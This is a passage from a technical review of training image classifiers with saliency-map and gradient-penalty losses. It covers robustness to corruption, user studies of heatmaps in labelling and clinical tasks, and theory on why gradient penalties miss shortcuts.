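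The first step corrects the maps for the classes that the network ranks highest for either picture, up to six in the experiments on small images and ten on ImageNet. These include wrong classes, whose maps the loss in Debiased-CAM never corrects.

The experiments used standard benchmarks with 15 types of image corruption at five strengths, with training only on the middle strength. Results are given as mean corruption error, which compares a network's errors with those of a fixed baseline network and can exceed 100. On CIFAR-10-C, which contains very small pictures, the error was 94.2 for the untreated network, 82.0 after fine-tuning on the labels alone and 30.4 with map alignment. The corresponding errors on CIFAR-100-C were 73.2, 69.2 and 48.7. On ImageNet-C, the method's error was 54.0, compared with 64.1 for AugMix, a widely used way of varying the training pictures.

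These gains are large, but the comparisons favor AR2. It trains a separate network for each corruption and tests it on that corruption, while AugMix trains one network without using the test corruptions. The fine-tuned network's result is also suspiciously poor. That network was trained on pictures with Gaussian noise, yet its corruption error for Gaussian noise was 166.0, compared with 68.5 for AugMix. Fine-tuning here means the full procedure without the alignment steps, so the network may have had too little training.

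The repairs transferred well to other corruptions. When a network repaired for one corruption was tested on another, its performance got worse in only 7 of 210 combinations on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, it got worse in 72 of the 210, by 0.84% on average.

It is less clear that attention explains the gains. *AR2* shows corrected maps in example pictures but doesn't measure how closely they match. There is also a simpler explanation for the accuracy. As in the earlier worked example, the networks end in an average and a weighted sum, so the map fixes the class score, apart from a constant:

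$$y^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij} + b^c$$

The alignment step does not change the final weights. If the loss compares raw maps, as its formula indicates, a network that produces the same map for a corrupted picture as for the clean one also produces the same class score. In that case, AR2 trains the network to give both pictures the same scores, which would help even if location were irrelevant. An extra run that matched only the scores would separate this effect from the effect of matching locations.

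### Consistent maps and consistent evidence

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, object to this family of losses because two maps can agree while the network uses different evidence. They instead build the reference by experiment, using a search that divides the picture into 16 regions and adds them one at a time. At each step, the search picks the region that does most to make the kept regions sufficient for the prediction and the rest of the picture insufficient. It stops when the kept regions alone give the class a score of 0.7. The loss then penalises the network if, in a flipped or otherwise transformed copy, the corresponding regions would not come first in the same order.

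They compared this with two earlier losses, GC and CGC, that penalize inconsistent gradient-based maps. Stability in the table is the overlap between the regions found before and after flipping the image. Insertion and deletion measure how the prediction changes as regions are added or removed in order of importance, so a faithful map has high insertion and low deletion. The last column comes from a separate run on the full ImageNet.

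| Training of a ViT-B/16 | Stability | Insertion | Deletion | Corruption error, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consistency loss | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 | 40.86 |
| GC | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 | 39.78 |
| CGC | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 | 38.98 |
| Search-based loss | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 | 38.75 |

The new loss nearly doubled stability and improved both tests of fidelity, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.28 points. Much of this follows from training the network to classify from a few regions, which is exactly what the insertion test measures. When Jiao and colleagues instead used a gradient-based method to check how well the maps located objects, the advantage mostly disappeared, and GC or CGC sometimes did better.

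The last column is the most relevant to degraded images because none of these networks was trained on corrupted images. All three losses lowered the corruption error, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 42.03. CGC's corruption error was within 0.23 points of the search-based loss's, even though CGC left map stability slightly below its starting value. In this experiment, a network's robustness to corruption had little to do with the stability of its maps.

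### Making maps stable without a reference

Other methods aim for stable maps without specifying where the saliency should be. At every step, adversarial training makes the small change to the picture that most increases the network's loss, then trains the network on the changed picture. The network learns to ignore small changes, and its input gradients become smoother as a side effect.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined this with a smoothing block. The block blurs the feature maps after an early layer, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights and adds the result to the originals. When they put Gaussian noise on the test pictures, the maps of ordinary networks changed fastest, adversarial training slowed the change and smoothing slowed it further. The effect of smoothing was largest on ImageNette, where the other results for input gradient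 maps were:

| Training | Accuracy | Output-side instability | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial | 70.8% | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 66.6% | 2.77 | 0.19 |

The fidelity test removes pixels in order of saliency and records how much the accuracy drops; a larger drop is better. Output-side instability is the change in the map divided by the change in the network's output, and lower is better. Bhusal and colleagues interpret its rise under adversarial training as a drawback, since the maps can change while the output hardly does. But the ratio can also rise harmlessly, when training reduces the change in the output more than the change in the map. If a map changes by 0.6 while the output changes by 0.3, the ratio is 2. If training cuts these changes to 0.3 and 0.1, the map changes half as much, but the ratio rises to 3.

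The loss of accuracy is harder to excuse, because a steady map of a blurred photograph is little use if the label is wrong. In a ten-class problem, the smoothed network misclassifies a third of the pictures, while the ordinary network classifies almost all of them correctly. The other scores don't reflect this, because Bhusal and colleagues calculated them only on pictures that all three networks classified correctly.

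Gentler training may avoid most of this drop in accuracy. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, also used ImageNette, but with a different network and a single step to find each harmful change. With their weakest setting, accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 89.0% for ordinary training, and the maps were more concentrated. With a setting ten times as strong, accuracy fell to 78.9%. They also trained pairs of networks from different random starting points, with a tenth of the training pictures swapped, and found that adversarial training made the maps within each pair more alike.

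A more direct approach is to penalise saliency on the background and then check whether the benefit survives corruption. *CAMBench-QR* (2025) does this for pictures containing QR codes, whose layout is known exactly. As the pictures got worse, more saliency leaked from the code into its surroundings. For the most stable of the map methods, leakage increased at a rate of 0.16 in the original network and 0.08 after training to minimise it. This training made the maps steadier without using a clean picture's map as a target.

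One can also change how the map is calculated without changing the network. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) adds an uncertainty estimate to a region search and reports more compact and stable explanations on unfamiliar pictures. Because the network stays the same, this can't improve the label or shift the network's attention back to the fish, but it also avoids the risk of training the network to produce a reassuring map.

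## Studies with people

Zhang and colleagues also ran two online studies to find out whether people notice the difference between corrected and uncorrected maps and whether corrected maps help them check a label. Both studies used the scenario of a smart camera that blurs its pictures for privacy, labels them, and displays a heatmap with each label. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

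The pictures were ten ImageNette photographs, one per class, each with no blur, weak blur (σ = 16) or strong blur (σ = 32). There were three kinds of map. The clean-image map is the ordinary network's map for the sharp photograph. The uncorrected map is the same network's map for the blurred photograph, and the corrected map comes from the Debiased-CAM network trained on random blur levels.

### Marking the important cells

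Thirty-two people completed the marking study. For each of the ten photographs, they first saw the sharp version with its label and ticked the most important cells on a 5-by-5 grid. On the next page they saw the photograph at a randomly chosen blur level, with all three maps side by side in random order, and gave each map 1 to 10 stars for how well it represented the label. Because they ticked the cells first, they couldn't copy their choices from a map.

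Zhang and colleagues averaged each map's saliency within every cell and correlated the result with people's ticks. The clean-image maps had the highest correlation. The corrected maps' correlation was 69.4% to 79.0% as high, and the uncorrected maps' was 21.3% to 43.7% as high. The maps ranked in the same order by stars. On blurred pictures, clean-image maps averaged 7.83 stars. As the blur increased, the average fell from 7.21 to 6.00 for corrected maps and from 4.98 to 3.05 for uncorrected maps.

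The participants' written reasons show that they were rating the maps' plausibility. They marked a map down if it highlighted other objects or was too wide or too narrow, and they liked maps that followed the object's outline. One participant preferred the corrected map of a golf ball because the clean-image map was "a little more oblong than the golf ball itself". If the classifier used only a small patch of dimples, the participants would probably have called a faithful map too narrow.

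### Checking the label of a blurred picture

The labelling study was closer to real use. In it, 155 people each judged seven of the ten photographs, for a total of 1,085 trials. Showing all ten would have let them work out the last labels by elimination. This time participants first saw the blurred picture, with the camera's label and just one map.

Participants then answered a "balls and bins" question by dividing 100% among the ten classes and "others" according to how likely each seemed, as if dropping 100 balls into labelled bins. The class with the highest share counted as their label, and the share they gave to the correct class counted as their confidence. Someone who put 45% on "dog" and 40% on "fish" for a picture of a fish would be wrong, but their answer would still show that they had seriously considered "fish", which a multiple-choice answer would not.

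They also rated how well the map represented the label and how helpful it was. The next page revealed the sharp photograph, and they gave both ratings again. The first ratings reflect what a user of the camera would think, and the second what people think once they know what is in the picture. These are the results before the reveal:

| | Weak blur, uncorrected map | Weak blur, corrected map | Strong blur, uncorrected map | Strong blur, corrected map |
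|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling errors | 18.2% | 9.5% | about 20% with any map | about 20% with any map |
| Confidence in the correct label | 75.4% | 82.8% | about 69% with any map | about 69% with any map |
| Map represents the label (1 to 10) | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Map is helpful (−3 to 3) | 0.15 | 1.56 | −0.49 | 0.60 |

Without blur, people labelled 99.0% of the pictures correctly whichever map they saw. Under weak blur, the corrected map nearly halved the errors. Under strong blur, it made no difference to accuracy, but people still rated it more helpful than the uncorrected map, so helpfulness ratings can't replace measurements of accuracy.

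Some participants also found that they had misjudged a map when they saw the sharp photograph. One thought an uncorrected map made a blurry garbage truck clearer, then saw that it was "in the wrong spot". Another criticised a clean-image map until the sharp photograph showed a dog. On average, people rated clean-image maps 7.7 before the reveal and 8.3 after it.

### How strong the evidence is

The ratings differ between maps by more than chance can plausibly explain (p < .0001), but the labelling result is much weaker. Because they were making many comparisons, Zhang and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, was below .001. The overall effects of map type on correct labelling (p = .0428) and on confidence (p = .0484) missed that threshold. Each combination of blur and map had about 120 trials,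 so the drop from 18.2% to 9.5% is a drop from roughly 22 errors to 11. The interaction between blur and map type wasn't significant either, so the data don't establish that corrected maps help more under weak blur than under strong blur.

The choice of photographs also favoured a clear result. Zhang and colleagues picked photographs whose clean-image maps suited the label, whose uncorrected maps were visibly wrong under strong blur, and whose corrected maps lay roughly in between. The uncorrected maps for these photographs agreed with the clean-image maps slightly less than was typical in the simulations. Choosing photographs this way is reasonable for testing whether people can see the difference at all, but it determined much of the ranking in the marking study in advance, and the sizes of the effects may not carry over to other photographs.

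Neither study had a condition without a map, so it is unclear whether the corrected map helped people recognise the picture or the uncorrected map misled them. Some comments support the first explanation. One participant, for example, recognised a church only after the map pointed to the steeple. An experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes the second plausible too. People tried to predict a classifier's answers after studying a few examples, and those whose examples came with an uninformative map, which highlighted whatever was visually striking, did worse than those who had no map. If misleading maps account for most of the difference in the labelling study, hiding the map on blurred pictures would work about as well as correcting it.

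The most serious limitation is that the label the camera gave was evidently always correct. Zhang and colleagues also always used the map for the correct label, even where the network would have misclassified the blurred picture. The instructions warned that the label might be wrong, but anyone who simply accepted it was right every time. One participant, shown a strongly blurred French horn, wrote of "flying a bit blind" and agreeing with the camera for lack of a better guess. The corrected map could therefore produce the same improvement by helping people see the object or by making them trust the label more. If the effect came only from trust and applied equally to wrong labels, the corrected map would raise people's acceptance of wrong labels from about 82% to about 90%.

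### When the model is wrong

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested this situation with 85 doctors and medical students. Each judged 80 chest X-rays, for which an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia. The suggestion came alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation, or with both, and it was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had already rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. This gives four cases, which Kayser and colleagues name by their likely effect:

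| | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestion | confusing | convincing |
| Wrong suggestion | revealing | misleading |

Clinicians were 4.9% less accurate with a saliency map than with no explanation in two kinds of cases: confusing ones, where a poor map made them doubt a correct suggestion from the model, and misleading ones, where a good map made them believe a wrong suggestion.

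An explanation loss that improves saliency maps in general would help people when the model's label is correct, which is the only case the Debiased-CAM labelling study covers. When the label is wrong, a better map does harm because it removes a sign of the error. Whether the loss helps overall depends on how often the model errs and how good its maps for wrong labels become. For Debiased-CAM, the quality of those maps is unknown because its explanation loss only trains maps for correct labels.

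When the classifier's suggestion was wrong, clinicians were 6.2% less accurate with written explanations than with saliency maps. Here too, people's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them, since they ranked the written explanations highest and the maps lowest. They also guessed that the system with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although both used the same classifier.

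A poor map may not reveal a classifier's error. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 94 radiographers and radiography students with a classifier that was wrong on 9 of 21 bone X-ray examinations. Participants gave a diagnosis first without help, then after seeing a heatmap, and finally after seeing the classifier's answer and its confidence. Overall accuracy was 52.2% without help, 52.8% after the heatmap and 60.6% after the answer. On examinations where the classifier was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% after the heatmap. On those that did show an injury or disease, it fell from about 66% to 58%, averaged over the two groups, and rose to 72% after the answer. Participants had to guess what the heatmap was evidence for because they saw it before the answer, and 40 of the 94 took part on a phone. A map shown with the classifier's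 answer on a larger screen might help more.

Results were similar for puzzles that require no medical knowledge. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to find the missing panel in a pattern, then showed them an AI system's answer, followed by an explanation of it as either a heatmap or text. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, but confidence stayed level after the answer and rose after the explanation.

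In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people puzzles on which the AI system was wrong four times out of ten. People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The groups with the AI system solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding a heatmap, text or the system's probabilities made no significant difference. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

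Some evidence favours saliency maps. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who had an explanation in terms of named concepts were 75% accurate, and those who also had saliency maps were 81.7% accurate. The difference may be due to chance, because the p-value was .09 on a one-tailed test, which checks only for an improvement.

Reviews confirm that the evidence on safety is the thinnest. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated various kinds of explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found an increase. Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong answers. Two of these found a benefit, both with explanations designed to make people think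 again. Two others found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the better studies in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map wasn't statistically significant.

### Why a map says little about a single error

A saliency map shows where the evidence for a prediction came from but not how good that evidence is. A surgeon quoted in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* complained that the map shows where the system is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions". When a classifier confuses two similar species of fox, the maps for the right and wrong labels may both cover the fox.

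Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how much a map helps predict errors, without using human judges. They trained two chest X-ray classifiers at one hospital and examined 303,768 decisions by each, there and at two other sites. For every decision, they calculated how concentrated the saliency was in a relevant region of the chest, and used this score together with the classifier's confidence to predict errors. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, adding the map never improved the prediction by more than 0.011. For one classifier, well-placed saliency went with correct answers at one hospital and with wrong answers at another. A person can see more in a map than this score measures, but the score is based on what users most often check, whether the highlighted region is sensible.

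People may trust a classifier more because its maps look good. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students input gradient maps from ordinary networks and from adversarially trained networks, with and without smoothing. The students rated the maps from the adversarially trained networks as more sufficient and trusted those networks' classifications more. They weren't asked to spot errors. Adversarial training greatly reduced accuracy on ImageNette, so a network with more convincing maps can deserve less trust.

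### Judging the model instead of the label

Maps help more consistently when people use them to find out what a model has learned. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 26 found a benefit in at least one condition, 33 found no effect and 14 found a harmful effect; many studies fall into more than one group. Maps tended to help people classify images themselves only when the model was right, and to help people judge the model when it was wrong. They helped most consistently when people looked for a bias, such as a model's reliance on the background.

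In two of the studies Müller reviewed, people who saw saliency maps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale, but they didn't reject it outright. Maps helped with spurious correlations but not with faults such as wrong labels in the training data. Professional developers sometimes stopped looking for problems once a few maps had shown them an apparent one.

People may also fail to object to a shortcut they can see. *When more precision is worse* (2026) examined how people rate explanations made of concepts rather than heatmaps. If a model had represented all the relevant features of a scene, people didn't mind that it also used irrelevant ones. If it had got the relevant features wrong, they rated it higher when it matched the background.

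The best-supported use of saliency maps is looking for biases. An explanation loss could make the maps hide a bias if it moves the highlight to the fish while the network still uses the angler. The studies of trust suggest that users would then be more confident in the result.

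## What mathematics says about penalising a map

### A clean map for every training picture

A network can have a clean map for every training picture and still rely on the angler. Let $t$ be 1 if there is an angler in the picture and 0 if there isn't, and suppose the score for "fish" depends on it like this:

$$f(t) = 3t^2 - 2t^3$$

The slope of this function is $6t(1-t)$, which is zero at $t=0$ and $t=1$. Every training picture has one of these two values, so the input gradient on the angler is always zero, and so is the penalty of Ross and colleagues. Yet adding the angler raises the score from $f(0)=0$ to $f(1)=1$. The slope is positive only for $t$ between 0 and 1. It peaks at 1.5 when $t=0.5$, which would be a half-transparent angler that no photograph shows.

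Checking the maps of new photographs wouldn't expose the problem. A photograph of a fish without an angler also has $t=0$, so its map is clean even though the missing angler makes its score too low.

A ReLU network can do the same with two units, for example $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.25) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.75)$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a similar example with one unit, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, but its slope is zero at 2. The slope at 0 is not zero, so a penalty on the slope at both values would be nonzero. Often, though, only the pictures that contain the shortcut have masks, and then a zero slope where the shortcut is present is enough to avoid the penalty.

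Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a blank image to the picture. The contributions then sum exactly to the change in output, which is 1 for the cubic function.

These examples concern the input gradient. If a network ends in an average and a weighted sum, its score is linear in the last feature maps, so a flat spot can't hide a cell's contribution from Grad-CAM. The risk in that case is that information about the angler moves into the cells over the fish, as described earlier. More generally, *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) points out that gradient maps can change while predictions stay the same.

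### Why a gradient penalty needs a smooth model

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, studied when a zero gradient at the training points does remove a shortcut everywhere else. They worked with Gaussian processes, which have an explicit formula for the fitted function. A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it on the training data. How closely the outputs at two points should agree depends on the distance between them:

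$$k(x,\tilde x) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i-\tilde x_i)^2}{2\theta_i^2}\Big)$$

The length scale $\theta_i$ sets how far feature $i$ has to move before the output can change much, so a long length scale gives a smooth function. Heo and colleagues put a Gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on $\theta_i^{-2}$. Its mean is $\alpha/\beta$, so a small ratio favours long length scales.

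There are two features, a relevant one, $x_1$, and a shortcut, $x_2$. The process receives the training labels and the information that the slope along $x_2$ is zero at every training point, which is what a completely successful gradient penalty would achieve. According to Theorem 1, changing the shortcut by $\delta$ still changes the output:

$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

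$\Theta$ stands for a quantity that grows at the given rate. The change can be small for all inputs only if $\alpha/\beta$ is small, which means the function is very smooth.

An example with two training points illustrates this. At the first point, both features are 0 and the label is −1. At the second, both are 1 and the label is 1. The slope along the shortcut is zero at both points. With length scales of 0.5, raising the shortcut from 0 to 1 while the relevant feature stays at 0 produces 49% of the full change from −1 to 1, barely less than the 50% it would produce without any information about slopes. The figure falls to 28% with length scales of 1 and to 7% with length scales of 2.

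The theorem can't hold as a strict inequality for all data, because if every label is 0, the fitted function is 0 everywhere and never changes. The proof also assumes that $\delta$ is much smaller than the distance to any training point, and it treats a matrix as fixed even though it depends on the length scales. It is safer to read the theorem as an argument that the remaining dependence on the shortcut shrinks as the function gets smoother, as it does in the two-point case.

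Giving the shortcut its own very long length scale would solve the problem in a Gaussian process. Heo and colleagues point out that a deep network has no such setting for individual features. Engineers can only smooth the whole network, usually with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which also weakens its response to the fish.

Heo and colleagues give a second result for two-layer ReLU networks. If the gradients on the shortcut are zero at a training image, the change in output is at most proportional to the size of the weights and the size of the perturbation. They state this as a two-sided estimate, but their proof supports only the upper bound. Small weights are therefore enough to limit the shortcut's effect, but the result doesn't show that they are necessary.

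An experiment with a three-layer network and two features matches the theory. With the gradient penalty but no weight decay, the boundary between the classes ran parallel to the shortcut's axis at the training points but curved elsewhere, and adding strong weight decay straightened it.

### Over-smoothing

A strong gradient penalty can make a network respond less to everything. Halving the gradients on both the fish and the angler cuts the squared penalty to a quarter but doesn't make the fish count for more relative to the angler. Heo and colleagues noticed this effect in their experiments and linked it to importance scores that aren't normalised.

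Ghitu and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much the input gradient could vary as the pixels changed, using photographs of skin lesions in which a coloured patch is the shortcut. For an ordinary network, the limit averaged 0.42 in the masked region and 0.45 elsewhere. With the gradient penalty, both figures were about 0.002, so the network had become almost equally flat on the patch and on the lesion. Average accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%, but accuracy on the worst group of pictures rose from 51.7% to 63.0%.

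Weight decay has a related side effect. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) analyse linear models that predict a label from concepts, some of which are causes of the label and others shortcuts. If nobody has marked which concepts are shortcuts, a penalty on the weights suppresses causes and shortcuts alike. When a cause and a shortcut always occur together, a penalty on the absolute values of the weights can even remove the cause and keep the shortcut.

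They also state that a squared penalty, the kind used in weight decay, never increases a shortcut's weight, but this isn't true in general. Suppose the label equals a relevant feature, a shortcut has a correlation of 0.8 with that feature, and both have a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the weights are 1 for the relevant feature and 0 for the shortcut. With a squared penalty of strength 1, they are about 0.40 and 0.24. The penalty is lower when correlated features share the weight, so the smoothing that a gradient penalty needs can make a model rely on a shortcut it would otherwise ignore.

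### Training against perturbations

The alternative is to change the masked pixels during training and require the correct label anyway. Heo and colleagues add a second classification loss for the most harmful change:

$$L = \ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \omega \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa} \ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),\,y\big)$$

The mask $m$ marks the irrelevant pixels as before, $\kappa$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and $\omega$ is the weight of the second loss. The formula contains no saliency map. In the cubic example, with $\kappa=1$, the perturbation can lower $t$ from 1 to 0, where the score drops sharply and the loss reveals the shortcut. With $\kappa=0.1$, it can only lower $t$ to 0.9, where the score is still 0.972.

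Finding the most harmful change exactly is too hard for a deep network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations:

- *Random noise.* The program averages the loss over several random changes to the masked pixels.
- *Gradient search.* It follows the gradient for seven steps towards a higher loss. This can miss the worst change. In the cubic example the gradient at $t=1$ is zero, so a search that starts there has no direction to follow.
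- *Interval bounds.* It calculates a range that must contain every possible output. If $t$ can be anything from 0 to 1, then $2t-0.5$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and after a ReLU between 0 and 1.5. Repeating this through the layers gives a range for each class score, and the loss uses the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for the others. The ranges become too wide in large networks.

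Ross and colleagues had avoided perturbations because someone must decide how to alter the irrelevant inputs in each domain. The most drastic choice is to train on the foreground alone. Both kinds of method also work only if someone can mark the shortcut in the input. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) describes this limitation for gradient penalties in the automatic grading of speech. A colour cast over a whole photograph would cause similar trouble, because a mask for it would also cover the fish.

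Theorem 2 gives an upper limit for training against perturbations, again for a Gaussian process:

$$\big|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\big| \;\le\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

A point counts as covered if the loss there is below a small threshold. $C$ is the largest distance, measured along the shortcut, from any point to the nearest covered one. $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest such distance to a training point, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. If the other three factors are 1, reducing $C$ from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the allowed change in the output from 1 to 0.1. Smoothness still helps, but good coverage can now make up for a lack of it.

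This guarantee is weaker than it looks because nobody can measure $C$ for a deep network trained on photographs, and the theorem does not show how to make $C$ small. The proof also assumes that covered points that differ only in the shortcut have the same output, but the loss threshold allows small differences.

Random noise has a further weakness when the shortcut fills many pixels. In Proposition 1, a linear model predicts a number $y$ from $D$ irrelevant features, each exactly equal to $y$ in the training data, and one relevant feature equal to $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$. Training adds independent noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The fitted weights are

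$$w_{\text{relevant}}=\frac{K}{D+K}, \qquad w_{\text{irrelevant}}=\frac{1}{D+K}\ \text{each}$$

With $K=10$ and 10 irrelevant features, the relevant weight is 0.5. With 90 irrelevant features, it falls to 0.1 and the irrelevant features have a combined weight of 0.9, because the noise cancels when the model averages 90 copies of the same cue. Noise that shifted all the copies together wouldn't cancel, and the relevant weight would stay at 10/11, or about 0.91, however many copies there were. The proposition is therefore evidence against independent noise in particular. Heo and colleagues expect the other approximations to perform poorly too, because the worst change is harder to find among many pixels.

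### The experiments of Heo and colleagues

Heo and colleagues compared these methods on four datasets. The first three columns give accuracy on the worst group of pictures, averaged over three runs. The last column gives relative core sensitivity, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when noise on the irrelevant region does less harm than noise on the relevant one.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plants | Skin lesions | Salient ImageNet |
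|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 52.5 |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% | – |
| Gradient search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 58.7 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% | – |
| Gradient search and penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 65.0 |
| Interval bounds and penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% | – |

In this version of Decoy-MNIST, half of each picture is a handwritten digit and the other half is a colour that reveals the label. In the test pictures, the colour belongs to a different digit. Combining the gradient penalty with interval bounds nearly doubled the worst-group accuracy of either one alone, and the input gradients may explain why. On the coloured half, the median size of the gradient was 0.0023 with the penalty and 6.7 with interval bounds. Relative to the gradient on the digit, it was 0.26 with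 the penalty and only 0.05 with interval bounds. The penalty had flattened the response to both halves. Interval bounds kept a strong response to the digit but left some response to the colour, as expected when half the pixels carry the same cue. With both losses, the gradient on the coloured half was small both in absolute terms and relative to the gradient on the digit.

The plant photographs show healthy or diseased leaves, and ordinary networks use the background. For the main test, Heo and colleagues replaced the background with its average colour. They also added noise to the background at different strengths, so small and large changes can be compared directly. With weak noise, worst-group accuracy was 66.1% for the gradient penalty and 67.2% for gradient search with the penalty. With noise 30 times as strong, it fell to 34.8% and 50.8% respectively. This fits the theory that a gradient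 penalty protects the network only near its training pictures.

Half of the non-cancerous skin lesions have a coloured patch beside them, and no cancerous ones do. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on non-cancerous lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. With gradient search added, accuracy was 69.6% on non-cancerous lesions without a patch and 70.4% on cancers. The runs varied a lot, so the ranking on this dataset is uncertain.

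Heo and colleagues also painted over the patches with the average colour. This lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with gradient search, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for the one trained with interval bounds and the penalty. Even the better network probably used the patch, although the painted area may itself have confused it.

The ImageNet test covers only six classes and about 600 pictures. Noise in the irrelevant regions lowered accuracy by 8.9 points for the ordinary network, 6.1 with the gradient penalty, 3.6 with gradient search and 0.8 with the combination.

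Heo and colleagues write that the combined methods beat their components on every dataset, but on the plants gradient search did slightly better without the penalty. The Decoy-MNIST results also benefit from the validation pictures with misleading colours that they used to choose the settings. An engineer who doesn't know about a shortcut wouldn't have such pictures. On the skin lesions, training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, and adding gradient search raised this to 7 times.

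Penalising a better map did not give better results. Integrated gradients would detect the cubic shortcut, but penalising them gave a worst-group accuracy of only 17.6% on Decoy-MNIST. In a small vision transformer, a penalty on attention maps left this accuracy at 8.1%, the same as ordinary training, while gradient search raised it to 37.4%.

### Penalising the steepest slope

Ghitu and colleagues keep the gradient penalty but apply it to the largest gradient that any change to the masked pixels can produce. For the cubic function, that gradient is 1.5, so the penalty no longer misses the shortcut. If the gradient on the masked pixels never exceeds $\delta^*$, a change of size $\epsilon$ to those pixels changes the output by at most $\delta^*\epsilon$.

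This follows from the mean value theorem. The bound in the paper has an extra term because the proof assumes that bounding the gradient also bounds how fast it changes. That is false in general. For example, $\sin(100t)/100$ has a slope that never exceeds 1, but a second derivative that reaches 100. The simpler bound doesn't need this assumption.

Ghitu and colleagues approximate the largest gradient by random sampling, search or interval bounds. The interval version builds on *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022), which introduced certified limits on how far an input gradient can move. All three published formulas measure how much the gradient changes from its value at the picture. For $f(t)=t$, this change is zero even though the output depends entirely on the shortcut, so the penalty on the gradient at the picture itself is still needed.

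On the plant images, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with the ordinary gradient penalty, 76.0% with Heo and colleagues' combination of interval bounds and penalty, and 82.3% with the new interval version. On the skin lesion images, the sampling version did best, with 78.2%. The interval version was sensitive to the network's design, and its accuracy on the decoy datasets dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers.

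They also found that the masks may contribute less than is usually assumed. On a version of MNIST with a telltale patch in one corner, they varied the share of training pictures that had masks. For the older methods and the search version, accuracy hardly changed with this share but fell quickly when they moved weight decay away from its tuned value. Only the interval version, which they had trained without weight decay, collapsed when there were no masks. The masks mattered somewhat more on a harder set of skin images. Researchers who tune weight decay only for the network with the explanation loss can therefore mistake an improvement from smoothing for an effect of the masks.

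### What carries over to new pictures

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, ask a different question, which is how many labels an explanation can save. They treat it as a constraint that rules out some of the models training could otherwise choose. Suppose there are $n$ labelled pictures and $k$ pictures with explanations, and training picks the model with the fewest label errors among those whose average explanation loss on the $k$ pictures is at most $\tau$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new pictures satisfies

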